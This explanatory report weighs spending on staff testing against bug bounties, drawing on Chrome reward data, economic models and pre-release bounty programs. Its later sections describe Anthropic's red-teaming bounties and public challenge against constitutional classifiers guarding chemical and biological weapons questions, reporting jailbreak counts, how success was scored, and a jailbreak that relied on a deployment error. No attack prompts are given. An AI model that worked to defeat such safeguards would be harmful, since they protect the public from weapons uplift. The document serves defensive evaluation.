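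Google's reward table also described its most sensitive products differently after July 2024. If reviewers reclassified some products as a result, this could explain part of the jump in Tier 0. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* dates a major change to Chrome's rewards to 28 August 2024, also within the study period. That change could have drawn bug hunters away from the main program, or drawn more attention to Google's bounties in general.

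The comparison programs' average reward rose by 76 percent even though their posted rewards hardly changed, presumably because the mix of bugs or the reviewers' decisions changed. Some of the rise in the main program's average reward could have the same causes.

### The cost of the next bug

Wang and colleagues don't calculate what each additional bug cost Google, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Before the increase, Google paid an average of $2,292 for 9.88 bugs a month of high severity or above, or about $22,600. Afterwards it paid an average of $7,558 for 15.33 bugs, or about $115,900. It was therefore spending $93,200 more each month and getting 5.45 more bugs, so each extra bug cost about $17,100:

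$$\frac{(15.33 \times 7{,}558) - (9.88 \times 2{,}292)}{15.33 - 9.88} \approx 17{,}100$$

This is more than twice the new average reward because Google also paid the higher rate for the bugs it would have received anyway. About $41,200 of the extra monthly spending went to the additional bugs and $52,000 to higher rewards for the original 9.88 bugs.

The same calculation gives about $11,500 for each extra bug of any kind, $13,900 for high-merit bugs and $17,600 for Tier 0 bugs. The Tier 0 figure is only slightly above the new average of $16,600 because there were few Tier 0 bugs before the increase. Raising a reward costs less when you are buying few flaws of that type to begin with.

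These estimates assume that the higher rewards caused the whole rise in both bugs and pay. If half of the additional high-severity bugs would have been reported anyway, each one that the higher rewards brought in cost about $31,900. If average pay would have risen by 76 percent without the higher rewards, as it did in the comparison programs, the figure falls to about $13,900. For bugs of all kinds, Wang and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the monthly rise is 3.9 to 22.0, which alone puts the cost of an extra bug between about $7,400 and $35,000.

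Even a rough cost per bug helps a vendor decide whether to hire a tester. At $17,100 per bug, a tester who costs $150,000 a year would match the bounty by finding about nine additional high-severity flaws a year. A tester who costs twice as much would need to find about 18. A vendor that looks only at the average reward of $7,558 would conclude that the first tester has to find about 20, and could wrongly decide against hiring. The bounty figure leaves out the cost of checking reports, so the tester's target is somewhat lower than these estimates.

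No equivalent figure exists for the next flaw that staff would find. Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether Google's internal processes would have found the same high-value bugs. They also found that monthly counts of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. If so, $17,100 may be too low an estimate for the next round of spending.

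### Why hunters move on

Hunters also have reasons to leave a program after a while. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards in 35 public HackerOne programs. They found that the chance of a hunter reaching a $k$-th bug in the same program falls roughly as $k^{-1.85}$, while the hunter's total reward rises only as $k^{1.40}$. They multiply the two to get the expected payoff:

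$$U_k \sim k^{-1.85} \times k^{1.40} = k^{-0.45}$$

For hunters who stay with one program, the expected payoff for the tenth bug is about a third of that for the first. For hunters who work across many programs, the expected payoff for the $k$th bug rises as $k^{0.19}$, so it is about one and a half times as high by the tenth bug. Hunters therefore do better by moving between programs.

The researchers couldn't observe how much time hunters spent searching. A hunter may leave because the remaining bugs are too hard to find or because another program looks more attractive, so a drop in reports is as hard to interpret as a lack of them.

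New programs seem to draw hunters away from existing ones. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' regression, each new program was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing program in the month it launched. The effect was smaller for older programs, perhaps because they had already lost the hunters most likely to leave. So a vendor can receive fewer reports even if its product and rewards stay the same.

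Most of the programs received a burst of reports in the first few weeks, and the rate then fell roughly as $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. Walshe and Simpson instead describe a fairly constant rate after the initial burst. The two findings are closer than they look, because a rate that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ drops by only about a quarter between the end of the first year and the end of the second, which is hard to see on a chart of cumulative reports.

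Later bugs also cost more. Maillart and colleagues found that a program's total rewards grow as the number of bugs to the power 1.27, so the next bug costs about 27 percent more than the average so far. In Google's case, the next high-severity bug cost more than twice the average. The gap was much larger there because a general increase in rewards raises the price of every bug that comes in afterward, whereas a program doesn't pay again for bugs it has already bought. A vendor can limit this extra cost by raising rewards only for the flaws it most wants.

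Another option is to recruit more hunters. Maillart and colleagues found that programs with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They recommend recruiting new people rather than trying to keep those who have already done well, and drawing hunters' attention to major updates, when there is new code to examine. But popular products may attract more hunters and also have more flaws, so adding hunters to a given program might not help as much. Zrahia and others, cited by Oyama and colleagues, found that duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately as more hunters joined during the COVID-19 pandemic. More hunters can therefore add triage work without finding many more flaws.

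## How should a vendor divide its money, according to economic models?

A vendor gets the most protection from a fixed budget when the last dollar it spends on testing prevents as much expected harm as the last dollar it spends on the bounty. If one of them prevents more, the vendor should move money there. Returns usually fall as spending rises, so each move narrows the gap. If the vendor spends $T$ on testing and $Y$ on the bounty, and $H$ is the expected harm that remains, the best split satisfies

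$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial T} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial Y}.$$

Each side is the harm that one more dollar would prevent.

Sprague and Wagner (2018), in *Economic Motivations for Software Bug Bounties*, apply a version of this rule to the cost of finding bugs. Suppose a developer does all the searching itself, and the last unit of searching costs it $500 but would cost an outside hunter $100. Both are better off if the developer pays the hunter any amount in between to do it. As the developer hands over more of the work, its own marginal cost falls and the hunters' rises, until the two are equal. If hunters cost more from the first unit onwards, the developer should do everything in-house, which may be why many companies have no bounty. Outsiders could in theory do all the searching, but Sprague and Wagner don't expect to see this.

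Their model treats a unit of searching as the same whether staff or outsiders do it. The browser data suggest otherwise, since the two groups reported somewhat different flaws. A vendor therefore has to compare the harm each group's searching prevents as well as its cost.

### Why the cheaper flaw can be the wrong one to buy

Suppose a vendor has spent $500,000 on testing and $500,000 on bounties. The testers found 100 flaws and the bounty hunters found 50, so the average cost per flaw was $5,000 for testing and $10,000 for bounties. But the last $100,000 of testing turned up only 5 flaws, while the last $100,000 of bounties turned up 8. If the flaws are equally harmful, the vendor should move money to bounties, even though they cost twice as much per flaw on average. If the testers' last 5 flaws were each twice as harmful as the hunters' last 8, it should move money to testing.

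The testing model of Brady, Anderson and Ball gives a simple version of the split. In that model, the yield of the next test falls in proportion to the testing already done. If dollars behave the same way on both routes, the next dollar prevents $k_T/T$ of harm in testing and $k_Y/Y$ in the bounty, where the two $k$'s measure how productive each route is. These are equal when

$$\frac{T}{Y} = \frac{k_T}{k_Y}.$$

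If testing is three times as productive as the bounty, a vendor with $1 million should spend $750,000 on testing and $250,000 on the bounty. The bounty still gets a quarter of the money because the first dollars spent on it are so productive. But a bounty has fixed costs, so a vendor with a small budget may do better without one.

A vendor can also pay researchers to build tools that find whole classes of flaws. In a model that eWEEK reported on, this improved security more than bounties, which mainly removed flaws that were easy to find.

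The proportional rule assumes that spending on one route doesn't change what the other can achieve. This is probably wrong, because hunters and attackers can't find a flaw that testers have already removed. Most of the formal models are about this interaction.

### A race against attackers

In the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, the vendor moves first, choosing a release time $t$ and announcing a bounty. Longer testing lowers the chance $K(t)$ that a severe flaw remains at release, with diminishing returns. Delay also reduces the product's lifetime earnings, and each week of delay costs more than the last.

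Hackers then decide how hard to search. There are $n$ ethical hackers, who hope to earn the bounty $p$ plus a boost to their reputation worth $r$, and $m$ malicious hackers, who hope to gain $W$ from an attack. Only the first finder gets anything. Doubling one's effort quadruples its cost, and $c_w$ and $c_b$ set how expensive effort is for ethical and malicious hackers respectively. Each ethical hacker ends up choosing an effort of

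$$\frac{K(r+p)}{(n+m)\,c_w}.$$

The formula for malicious hackers is the same, with $W$ in place of $r+p$ and $c_b$ in place of $c_w$. People search harder when the prize is larger, when there is more likely to be something to find, and when they have fewer rivals.

If a severe flaw remains, an ethical hacker finds it first with probability

$$P = \frac{n}{n+m}\left[1+\frac{mK}{(n+m)(n+m-1)}\left(\frac{r+p}{c_w}-\frac{W}{c_b}\right)\right].$$

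Otherwise an attacker does, and the vendor loses $L$. The vendor's expected cost from severe flaws is therefore $K[(1-P)L + Pp]$. The bounty that minimises it, for a given release time, is

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left[L+\frac{c_w}{c_b}W-r\right]-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(m+n)(m+n-1)}{m}\,\frac{c_w}{K}.$$

The first part raises the best bounty as the vendor's loss and the attackers' gain increase, and lowers it when hunters value recognition more. Each extra unit of loss adds only half a unit to the bounty, because a higher reward also costs the vendor more when an ethical hacker would have won anyway. The second part lowers the bounty when a flaw is unlikely to be there, since a larger reward then does little to make people search harder. For minor flaws, the vendor should pay half the expected cost of a user running into one.

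### A worked example

Take two hackers of each kind, with both effort costs at 2. In arbitrary units, a breach costs the vendor 40, attackers gain 10 from it, and the reputation reward is worth 4. The formula reduces to

$$p = 23 - \frac{6}{K}.$$

If there is an even chance that a severe flaw remains, so $K = 0.5$, the best bounty is 11. It raises the chance that ethical hackers find the flaw first from 37.5 percent to about 60 percent. They would sometimes find it first without a bounty because some would search for the recognition alone.

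The bounty lowers the vendor's expected breach losses by about 4.6 units and costs about 3.3 in rewards, for a net gain of 1.26. If the program's fixed costs exceed that gain, it isn't worth having. The model also assumes that a bounty stops ethical hackers from publishing flaws without warning. If such a publication would cost the vendor a tenth as much as a breach, preventing it adds another 0.75 to the gain.

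Better testing makes the bounty less useful. At $K = 0.4$ the best bounty falls to 8 and the net gain, ignoring secrecy, falls to 0.43. The best bounty reaches zero at about $K = 0.26$.

Google did the opposite, raising its top Chrome rewards as the browser became more secure. The formula is consistent with this if the stakes also rose, for instance because a serious Chrome flaw became more valuable to attackers. So a vendor shouldn't cut its rewards just because its testing has improved.

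Two of the model's assumptions probably make the bounty look better than it is. In the model, someone always finds a remaining severe flaw, but the evidence on rediscovery suggests that some stay hidden for years. The vendor's own staff also stop looking for flaws after release in the model, although in practice they often continue.

### Testing longer or releasing sooner

Suppose the vendor in this example could cut $K$ from 0.5 to 0.4 by testing for another month. The costs below include rewards but not the cost of the delay.

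| Release | Best bounty | Chance of a breach | Vendor's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | No program | 31.3% | 12.5 |
| Now | 11 | 19.8% | 11.2 |
| In a month | No program | 24.0% | 9.6 |
| In a month | 8 | 18.7% | 9.2 |

The extra month of testing saves the vendor 2.9 without a bounty but only about 2.07 with one, because ethical hackers would have caught some of the flaws that the testing removes. If a month's delay costs 2.5 in lost business, the vendor should wait only if it has no bounty.

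Gal-Or and colleagues prove more generally that, in their basic model, a vendor with reason to offer a bounty always releases earlier than it would without one. Users aren't necessarily worse off. In the example, they are less likely to suffer a breach with a bounty and an early release than with no bounty and a later release, though they would be safest with both the bounty and the extra month.

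The researchers say that this result holds within the model and isn't general advice to ship early. The basic model assumes that the vendor can check reports and fix flaws without delay. If patching is slow, a known flaw stays open while engineers work on it, which can cancel the advantage of releasing sooner. Receiving many poor reports has a similar effect. The result also weakens if the vendor loses little by waiting.

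Gal-Or and colleagues call testing and bounties complementary, meaning that a vendor should have both, with the bounty as an extra layer over strong testing. This can hold even when one reduces the value of the other. In the example, the bounty makes the extra month less valuable, but the month still saves more than the whole bounty program does.

The model has no separate testing budget, since the only cost of testing is delay. A vendor with a fixed release date can still use the same reasoning to decide whether to hire more testers. If it already plans to run a bounty, extra testers who would cut $K$ from 0.5 to 0.4 are worth about 2.07 to it, so it should hire them if they cost less than that.

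### Keeping testers on after release

A vendor's own testers can also keep working after release. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, compared this with ending testing at release, for custom-built business software. Continued testing made the best release date earlier and left more undetected bugs at launch, but it lowered the expected number of failures in use and the total cost.

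Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, give the arithmetic behind a similar result. Suppose testers find a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining bugs each week, a week of testing costs $v$, and a bug that a customer runs into costs $w$. With $N$ bugs left, another week of testing prevents about $\lambda N w$ in later costs, so it is worth continuing until

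$$N = \frac{v}{\lambda w}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a testing team costs $20,000 a week and finds 5 percent of the remaining bugs each week, and each bug left in the released product costs the vendor $40,000. The vendor should stop testing when ten bugs remain, because the team would then find an average of half a bug a week, which saves $20,000, the same amount the team costs.

Another week of testing before release costs the vendor the team's pay and a week of lost business, while a week of testing after release costs only the pay. Testing can therefore still be worthwhile when it no longer justifies delaying the release. Roy and Bagchi show that minimizing total cost always involves testing past the release date.

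This logic assumes that the vendor can fix copies customers already have. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, point out that a patch costs about the same to produce whether a thousand or a million people install it. A vendor with a larger market therefore has more reason to release early with more bugs and invest in fixing them later.

These three models describe bugs in general and fit security flaws less well. A customer who hits an ordinary bug usually has no wish to exploit it, but an attacker may do great damage before the vendor knows anything is wrong. In Roy and Bagchi's model, this would make $w$ much larger, which favors a later release.

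The equal-return rule also applies to the choice between bug bounties and staff testing after release. A vendor with $200,000 to spend at that point can put it into rewards or keep a couple of testers on the product.

### When would-be attackers take the reward

In Zhou and Hui's model (*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, 2026), the vendor's staff compete with outsiders to find a flaw, and hackers choose whether to report or misuse it. Each party's chance of finding it first is its own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a number $d$, which represents how hard the flaw is to find. Unlike in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, it is possible that nobody finds the flaw.

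Offering a reward divides hackers into three groups. Some wouldn't have searched for flaws without it. Others would have attacked but now report what they find for the money instead. The rest still attack because they gain more from an attack than the vendor will pay.

As an invented example, suppose that without a bounty, staff put in 4 units of effort, attackers who could be bought off put in 2, committed attackers put in 2, and $d$ is 2. An attacker finds the flaw first with probability 4/10, or 40 percent. Now suppose the vendor offers a reward and cuts staff effort to 3. The reward attracts newcomers who put in 2, and the attackers who can be bought off keep searching but report what they find. Only the committed attackers are still a threat, and they find the flaw first with probability 2/11, or about 18 percent.

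Zhou and Hui give two reasons for the vendor to cut its own effort when it offers a bounty. Its staff are less likely to find the flaw first when more people are looking, and being beaten to it does less harm if the finder only wants a reward. The vendor still searches because it saves the reward if its staff find the flaw first. Committed attackers may respond to the cut by trying harder, but Zhou and Hui prove that a bounty the vendor finds worthwhile always makes the system more secure overall.

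A bounty is worthwhile for a vendor if either its staff are much less efficient than outsiders at finding flaws, which is the usual argument for outsourcing, or enough of its potential attackers would take the money. A company with excellent testers can therefore still benefit, because the reward leads some hackers to report flaws they would otherwise exploit.

Zhou and Hui suggest that this may explain why Google and Meta embraced bounties while Oracle criticized them. Many people can casually probe a public website, and some may be willing to sell a flaw to its owner. Fewer people know Oracle's business software well enough to attack it, and those who do may expect to gain more than a bounty would pay. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't test it with data on either group.

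### How many hunters to invite

Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that the best number of expert hunters to invite to a private program, against $m$ attackers, is

$$n^* = \frac{\sqrt{9m^2-10m+1}-(m-1)}{4}.$$

For ten attackers, this is 4.8, or about five people, and for larger numbers it stays close to half the number of attackers. The reasoning is that each new participant reduces everyone else's chance of winning, so everyone searches less hard.

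However, the formula doesn't seem to follow from the rest of the model. For two attackers, it recommends about one hunter. But in the worked example, adding a third hunter to the existing two lowers the vendor's expected cost from 11.2 to 10.2 if the bounty stays at 11, and to 9.7 if the vendor cuts the bounty to 3, the new best level. The derivation appears to put the best bounty into the vendor's profit and then hold that bounty fixed while the number of hunters changes. The formula is therefore a poor basis for choosing the size of a program, although people probably do search less hard when many others are searching.

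Zhou and Hui give a different reason to be wary of a large crowd. The vendor offers everyone the same reward, so a reward high enough to win over an attacker also attracts people who were never a threat. If there are many of these people and they are not very good at finding flaws, paying them can cost the vendor more than their help is worth. One remedy is to pay less for less useful work. Apple, for example, has paid at most half the full reward for a report without a working exploit.

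This objection matters less to a vendor that cares more about security than profit. In Zhou and Hui's model, adding harmless hunters always improves security, even when it makes the program unprofitable. Government departments may therefore have reason to invite more people than a company would.

Triage puts a more practical limit on the number of hunters. In an extension of the model, Zhou and Hui assume that staff who check invalid reports have less time to look for flaws themselves. Penalising hunters for invalid reports reduces this burden, but it also makes them spend more time checking their findings and less time searching. A vendor that relies heavily on outsiders can lose more from these penalties than it gains. Faster triage doesn't have this drawback, so a vendor may get more from its next dollar by spending it on triage than on testers or rewards.

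### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether better testing should lead a vendor to pay smaller bounties. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model it should, because there is less left to find. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?* (Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar, 2024) concludes that stronger existing security can go with either a higher or a lower bounty.

Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues count the risks that remain after a hunter finds a flaw, including the risk that the flaw leaks out of the program. They find that companies whose flaws are harder to patch should offer lower bounties. This makes sense if a report creates a secret that could leak before the company can fix the flaw. Such a company may benefit more from spending its next dollar on faster repairs than on a higher reward.

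The models also differ on how a vendor should respond when attacks become more profitable. In Gal-Or and colleagues' formula, the vendor should raise its bounty. Ethical and malicious hackers never change sides in their model, so a higher reward works only by making the ethical ones search harder. In Zhou and Hui's model, the vendor can also use the reward to buy off attackers, but this may become too expensive if many harmless hunters would collect the higher reward too. The vendor may then do better to lower the reward and stop trying to win over attackers.

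A vendor could check which model fits its situation better. If most people who report flaws are professionals who would never sell to criminals, the first model is probably closer. If a flaw in its product has a known black-market price and hunters openly compare it with the bounty, the second model is more relevant.

*Security Investment and Pricing Decisions in Competitive Software Markets* (Chamnisampan, 2025) adds competition between two companies. A bounty does better when customers care a lot about security and ethical hackers are likely to report what they find, while in-house protection suits a company that has to rebuild its credibility from a weaker position. But each company in the model must choose one approach, so the model can't show how to divide money between the two approaches.

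These models don't give a vendor a percentage to put in its budget. Gal-Or and colleagues' formula requires the number of attackers, their expected gains and the chance that a severe flaw remains, and a vendor can only guess at most of these. The models are more reliable for the direction of an effect. For example, a vendor can be fairly confident that a larger loss from a breach justifies a larger bounty, because Zhou and Hui reach the same conclusion as Gal-Or and colleagues from quite different assumptions.

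### The vendor's best split and society's

The splits described so far are best for the vendor, but users, and sometimes people who have never used the product, also lose when attackers exploit a flaw. In Sprague and Wagner's extreme case, a vendor that bears none of the damage spends nothing on finding bugs. Real vendors lose customers and pay for repairs, so they spend something, but probably less than they would if they had to cover everyone's losses. Under the bounty formula, a vendor that had to compensate users would raise its bounty by half of the extra loss.

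In the table of release choices, the vendor with a bounty skipped the extra month of testing because it would save 2.07 and cost 2.5. That month would have lowered the chance of a breach by about 1.1 percentage points. For the vendor and its users together, the delay is worthwhile if a breach costs users more than about 39 units, close to the vendor's own loss of 40. The vendor may therefore stop testing too soon when breaches mostly hurt users, even though its decision is right for its own finances.

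Zhou and Hui find that vendors never set bounties higher than is best for society and often set them lower. A bounty isn't a loss to society, because the hunter gains what the vendor pays. The vendor also isn't compensated for the hunters' gains or for turning people away from harmful work.

An inefficient vendor does too much of its own searching for flaws because it wants to avoid paying rewards, even when outsiders could do the work at a lower cost. If the vendor is very efficient, it searches too little, because it ignores the effort outsiders would save if its staff found the flaw.

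The right policy depends on how efficient the vendor is. A fine for breaches encourages a vendor to raise both its bounty and its own effort, which helps if the vendor is efficient. A subsidy for rewards suits an inefficient vendor because it raises the bounty but leads the vendor to search less. Applying either policy to the wrong kind of vendor can leave society worse off. The European Union has used subsidies, sponsoring bounties for some open-source software since 2017.

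In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases its software later than is best for society, and with fewer bugs. This seems to conflict with the idea that vendors test too little. The likely reason is that a monopolist charges more and sells to fewer people, so it gains less from releasing early and spreading the cost of patches over many copies. An earlier version of the paper, from 2003, also includes competition between two companies. The company with the more valuable product then releases sooner than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but also invests more in patches.

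The two conclusions are about different problems. A monopolist may delay useful software for too long, but it may also release too early because it ignores some of the harm that the software's flaws cause. The delay could easily matter more when the bugs are minor, but the ignored harm is probably the larger problem when a flaw could badly hurt people who never bought the product.

*Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor that hosts its own software bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor therefore ignores less of that cost when it divides its budget. The split between testing and bounties that is best for the vendor should then be closer to the one that is best for society, at least for the losses that reach it.

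The interests of the vendor and its users also differ over secrecy about unpatched flaws, which benefits the vendor but can harm users. Gal-Or and colleagues leave that harm out of their calculations, but they suggest limiting how long flaws stay secret and releasing fuller details once a patch is available. A time limit would also give the vendor a reason to spend more on repairs, since it would have to finish them before the details came out.

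## Can outsiders be paid to search before release?

In most of these models, staff search before release and outsiders search after it. But Microsoft and Anthropic, like Netscape before them, have paid outsiders to search unfinished products and have published some of the results.

### The Internet Explorer 11 preview

Before 2013, Microsoft didn't pay outsiders directly for reporting flaws, but brokers bought flaws for defensive purposes, such as protecting their own customers. Microsoft had studied what researchers did with the flaws they found in its products. Three years earlier, most had still reported them directly to Microsoft, even though brokers were already offering cash. Since then, more had begun to hold flaws back.

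Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* explains that many brokers didn't buy flaws in beta software, so a hunter who found one in a preview could earn more by waiting for the final version. Microsoft then learned about the flaw only when customers were about to install the software or had already installed it.

Microsoft offered up to $11,000 for a critical flaw in the preview of Internet Explorer 11, at a time when hardly anyone else would buy one. The offer covered only the preview's first 30 days, from June 26 to July 26, 2013. Flaws that someone had already reported to Microsoft or a broker didn't qualify, according to Microsoft (2013). The company wanted people who already sold to brokers to come forward sooner. It wasn't trying to outbid the black market, where prices were often much higher.

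The Hacker News (2013) reported that Microsoft paid six researchers just over $28,000 for 15 flaws. According to bit-tech's *Microsoft announces first bug bounty payouts*, one researcher received $5,500 for five flaws, and James Forshaw received $4,400 for four, plus a $5,000 bonus for finding a design flaw. Without the bonus, those nine flaws cost $1,100 each, a tenth of the advertised maximum. The average for all 15 was about $1,870, between what Google and Mozilla were paying for browser flaws around that time. Microsoft doesn't seem to have paid extra to get the reports early, perhaps because it had so few rival buyers.

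The best evidence that the bounty worked is a comparison with the previous version, Internet Explorer 10. Microsoft's *Bounty News Update* reports that the company received no reports serious enough for a security bulletin in the first 30 days of that version's beta. Some of the new entries also came from people who had previously reported bugs only through brokers and after the beta period, which fits Microsoft's explanation of why hunters had been waiting.

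However, this is one product with no control group. Internet Explorer 11 may simply have had more flaws to find. Microsoft launched the bounty alongside a $100,000 reward for new attack techniques, and the publicity could have attracted researchers by itself. Microsoft also didn't say how many of the 15 flaws would have justified a bulletin. Even so, the change was large, and the bounty is the most plausible explanation.

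It is less clear how many of these flaws Microsoft would otherwise have missed. Hunters might have sold some of them to brokers a few months later, and Microsoft's own testers might have found others before the final release. Suppose staff would have found half of them in time, and attackers would have found one in five of the rest first. Every ten rewards would then have prevented one attack. At $1,870 per flaw, the rewards would have paid for themselves if an attack cost more than about $18,700, which seems likely for a browser with so many users. Atefi and colleagues likewise advise vendors to reward flaws in development versions.

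### Anthropic's invited testers

On August 8, 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet deployed. It asked researchers to apply for an invitation by August 16. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

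*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied and that Anthropic used one of its models to score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Payment rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic told participants how the system was built, and for most of the program it let them revise each report once after learning which answers had passed.

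Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), so Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of searching. A tester paid $150,000 a year costs about $75 an hour. The $20 figure excludes Anthropic's staff time and any platform fees, and participants may have overstated their hours. Many of those hours also came from people with less experience than a professional tester, so the lower rate wasn't necessarily better value.

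A bigger problem is that the participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic couldn't have sold a product like that. The result suggests that very strict classifiers are hard to get past, but it is much weaker evidence about the more permissive ones that customers would use.

One bounty report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on an error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. A test of the classifiers alone could have missed that error.

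### A public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The participant count includes only people who passed the first level, so more people probably tried.

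Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000, including prizes for two teams that hadn't qualified for the original offer.

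This works out at about $15 per hour of searching, but only the winners were paid. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that they spent 50 hours each on average, so they earned about $275 an hour. The other participants searched for about 3,500 hours in total without pay.

The open crowd and the invited testers faced different questions, and Anthropic had been working to make the classifiers less restrictive, so the results don't show that the crowd found in a week what the testers had missed in two months. Participants also learned right away from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as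 they appeared.

### Testing just before launch

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only bounty, this time on classifiers it was about to deploy. It invited people from the 2024 program, accepted new applications and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The bounty closed on May 18, four days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with this kind of protection.

Anthropic published too little about the results for an outsider to compare the bounty with the company's other testing. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the bounty and other red teaming revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company had found effective remedies. It doesn't say how many of the jailbreaks came from the bounty or what they cost.

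The safeguards report lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for the bounty that continued after launch. Anthropic calculates that the top reward is worth $520 an hour if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, but that rate applies only to someone who succeeds. Participants in the public challenge found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a $26,000 reward is worth only about $7 per hour of searching. Strong bounty hunters can expect to do much better than average, but a developer that wants a large crowd may have to offer more than the $520 figure suggests.

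### What later versions changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four versions of the classifiers. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Version | Model protected | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
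|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last-generation results may come from the May 2025 bounty, which used the same model, but Cunningham and colleagues don't identify the bounty. Some of the later testing may have happened after release.

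The previous generation of the system checked requests and answers separately, and further testing exposed weaknesses in this design. Later versions judge each answer together with the request. The production version runs a check that takes very little computation on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial, it flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. Anthropic says it needs about 1 percent more computation, compared with 23.7 percent more for the first generation. People testing this version were therefore attacking a system that Anthropic could sell.

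Anthropic also raised the bounty's top reward to $35,000 and moved money towards jailbreaks that answered more questions. It paid extra for more detailed answers, whereas in 2024 participants had little reason to improve an answer once it reached the halfway mark. It also gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, which improved the quality of their reports.

The production version had about a quarter as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the last generation. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Anthropic had also replaced half the questions. The newer system is probably harder to jailbreak, but these counts alone are weak evidence.

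Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's participants had sent 569,000 queries without finding any. An unclaimed reward therefore doesn't prove that safeguards are secure, and a developer may get more from a few leading experts than from a larger crowd.

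### Is early access worth the trouble?

Swiss Post opened its new electronic voting system to hackers from February 25 to March 24, 2019. The Swiss federal and cantonal authorities required such a test before first use, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

The hackers didn't get into the electronic ballot box, and the test produced only 16 minor flaws, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. But Swiss Post had also published the source code, and three researchers who read it before the test began found three critical flaws that could have let someone manipulate votes without detection, according to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*. Swiss Post decided to correct the code and withheld the system from the May 19 votes, as it announced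 in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019).

In this case, access to the code mattered more than the invitation to attack. The security company SCRT noted that participants in the test couldn't directly reach the back end, where some of the worst attacks would take place. Swiss Post (2026) says that 20 selected people could examine the system in more detail in its 2026 test. It received 85 reports from that test, confirmed six of them, and paid about 38,000 francs in rewards.

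Early access can delay a release, as it did in Switzerland, but the search itself doesn't have to. Microsoft ran its bounty during a preview that customers were getting anyway. Leaving enough time for repairs is harder. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that fixing a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. A bounty that closes four days before launch leaves time only for the easier repairs. If researchers find a more serious weakness, the developer has to postpone the launch or release the product with that weakness.

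Starting much earlier leaves more time but means testing a version that customers may never use, as in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a prototype early and then paying for a shorter search of the nearly finished version. Anthropic's bounties roughly followed this pattern in 2024 and 2025, and it ran another before launching Fable 5 in 2026. Maillart and colleagues found that most bounty programs receive a burst of reports in their first few weeks, so a short search may also be good value.

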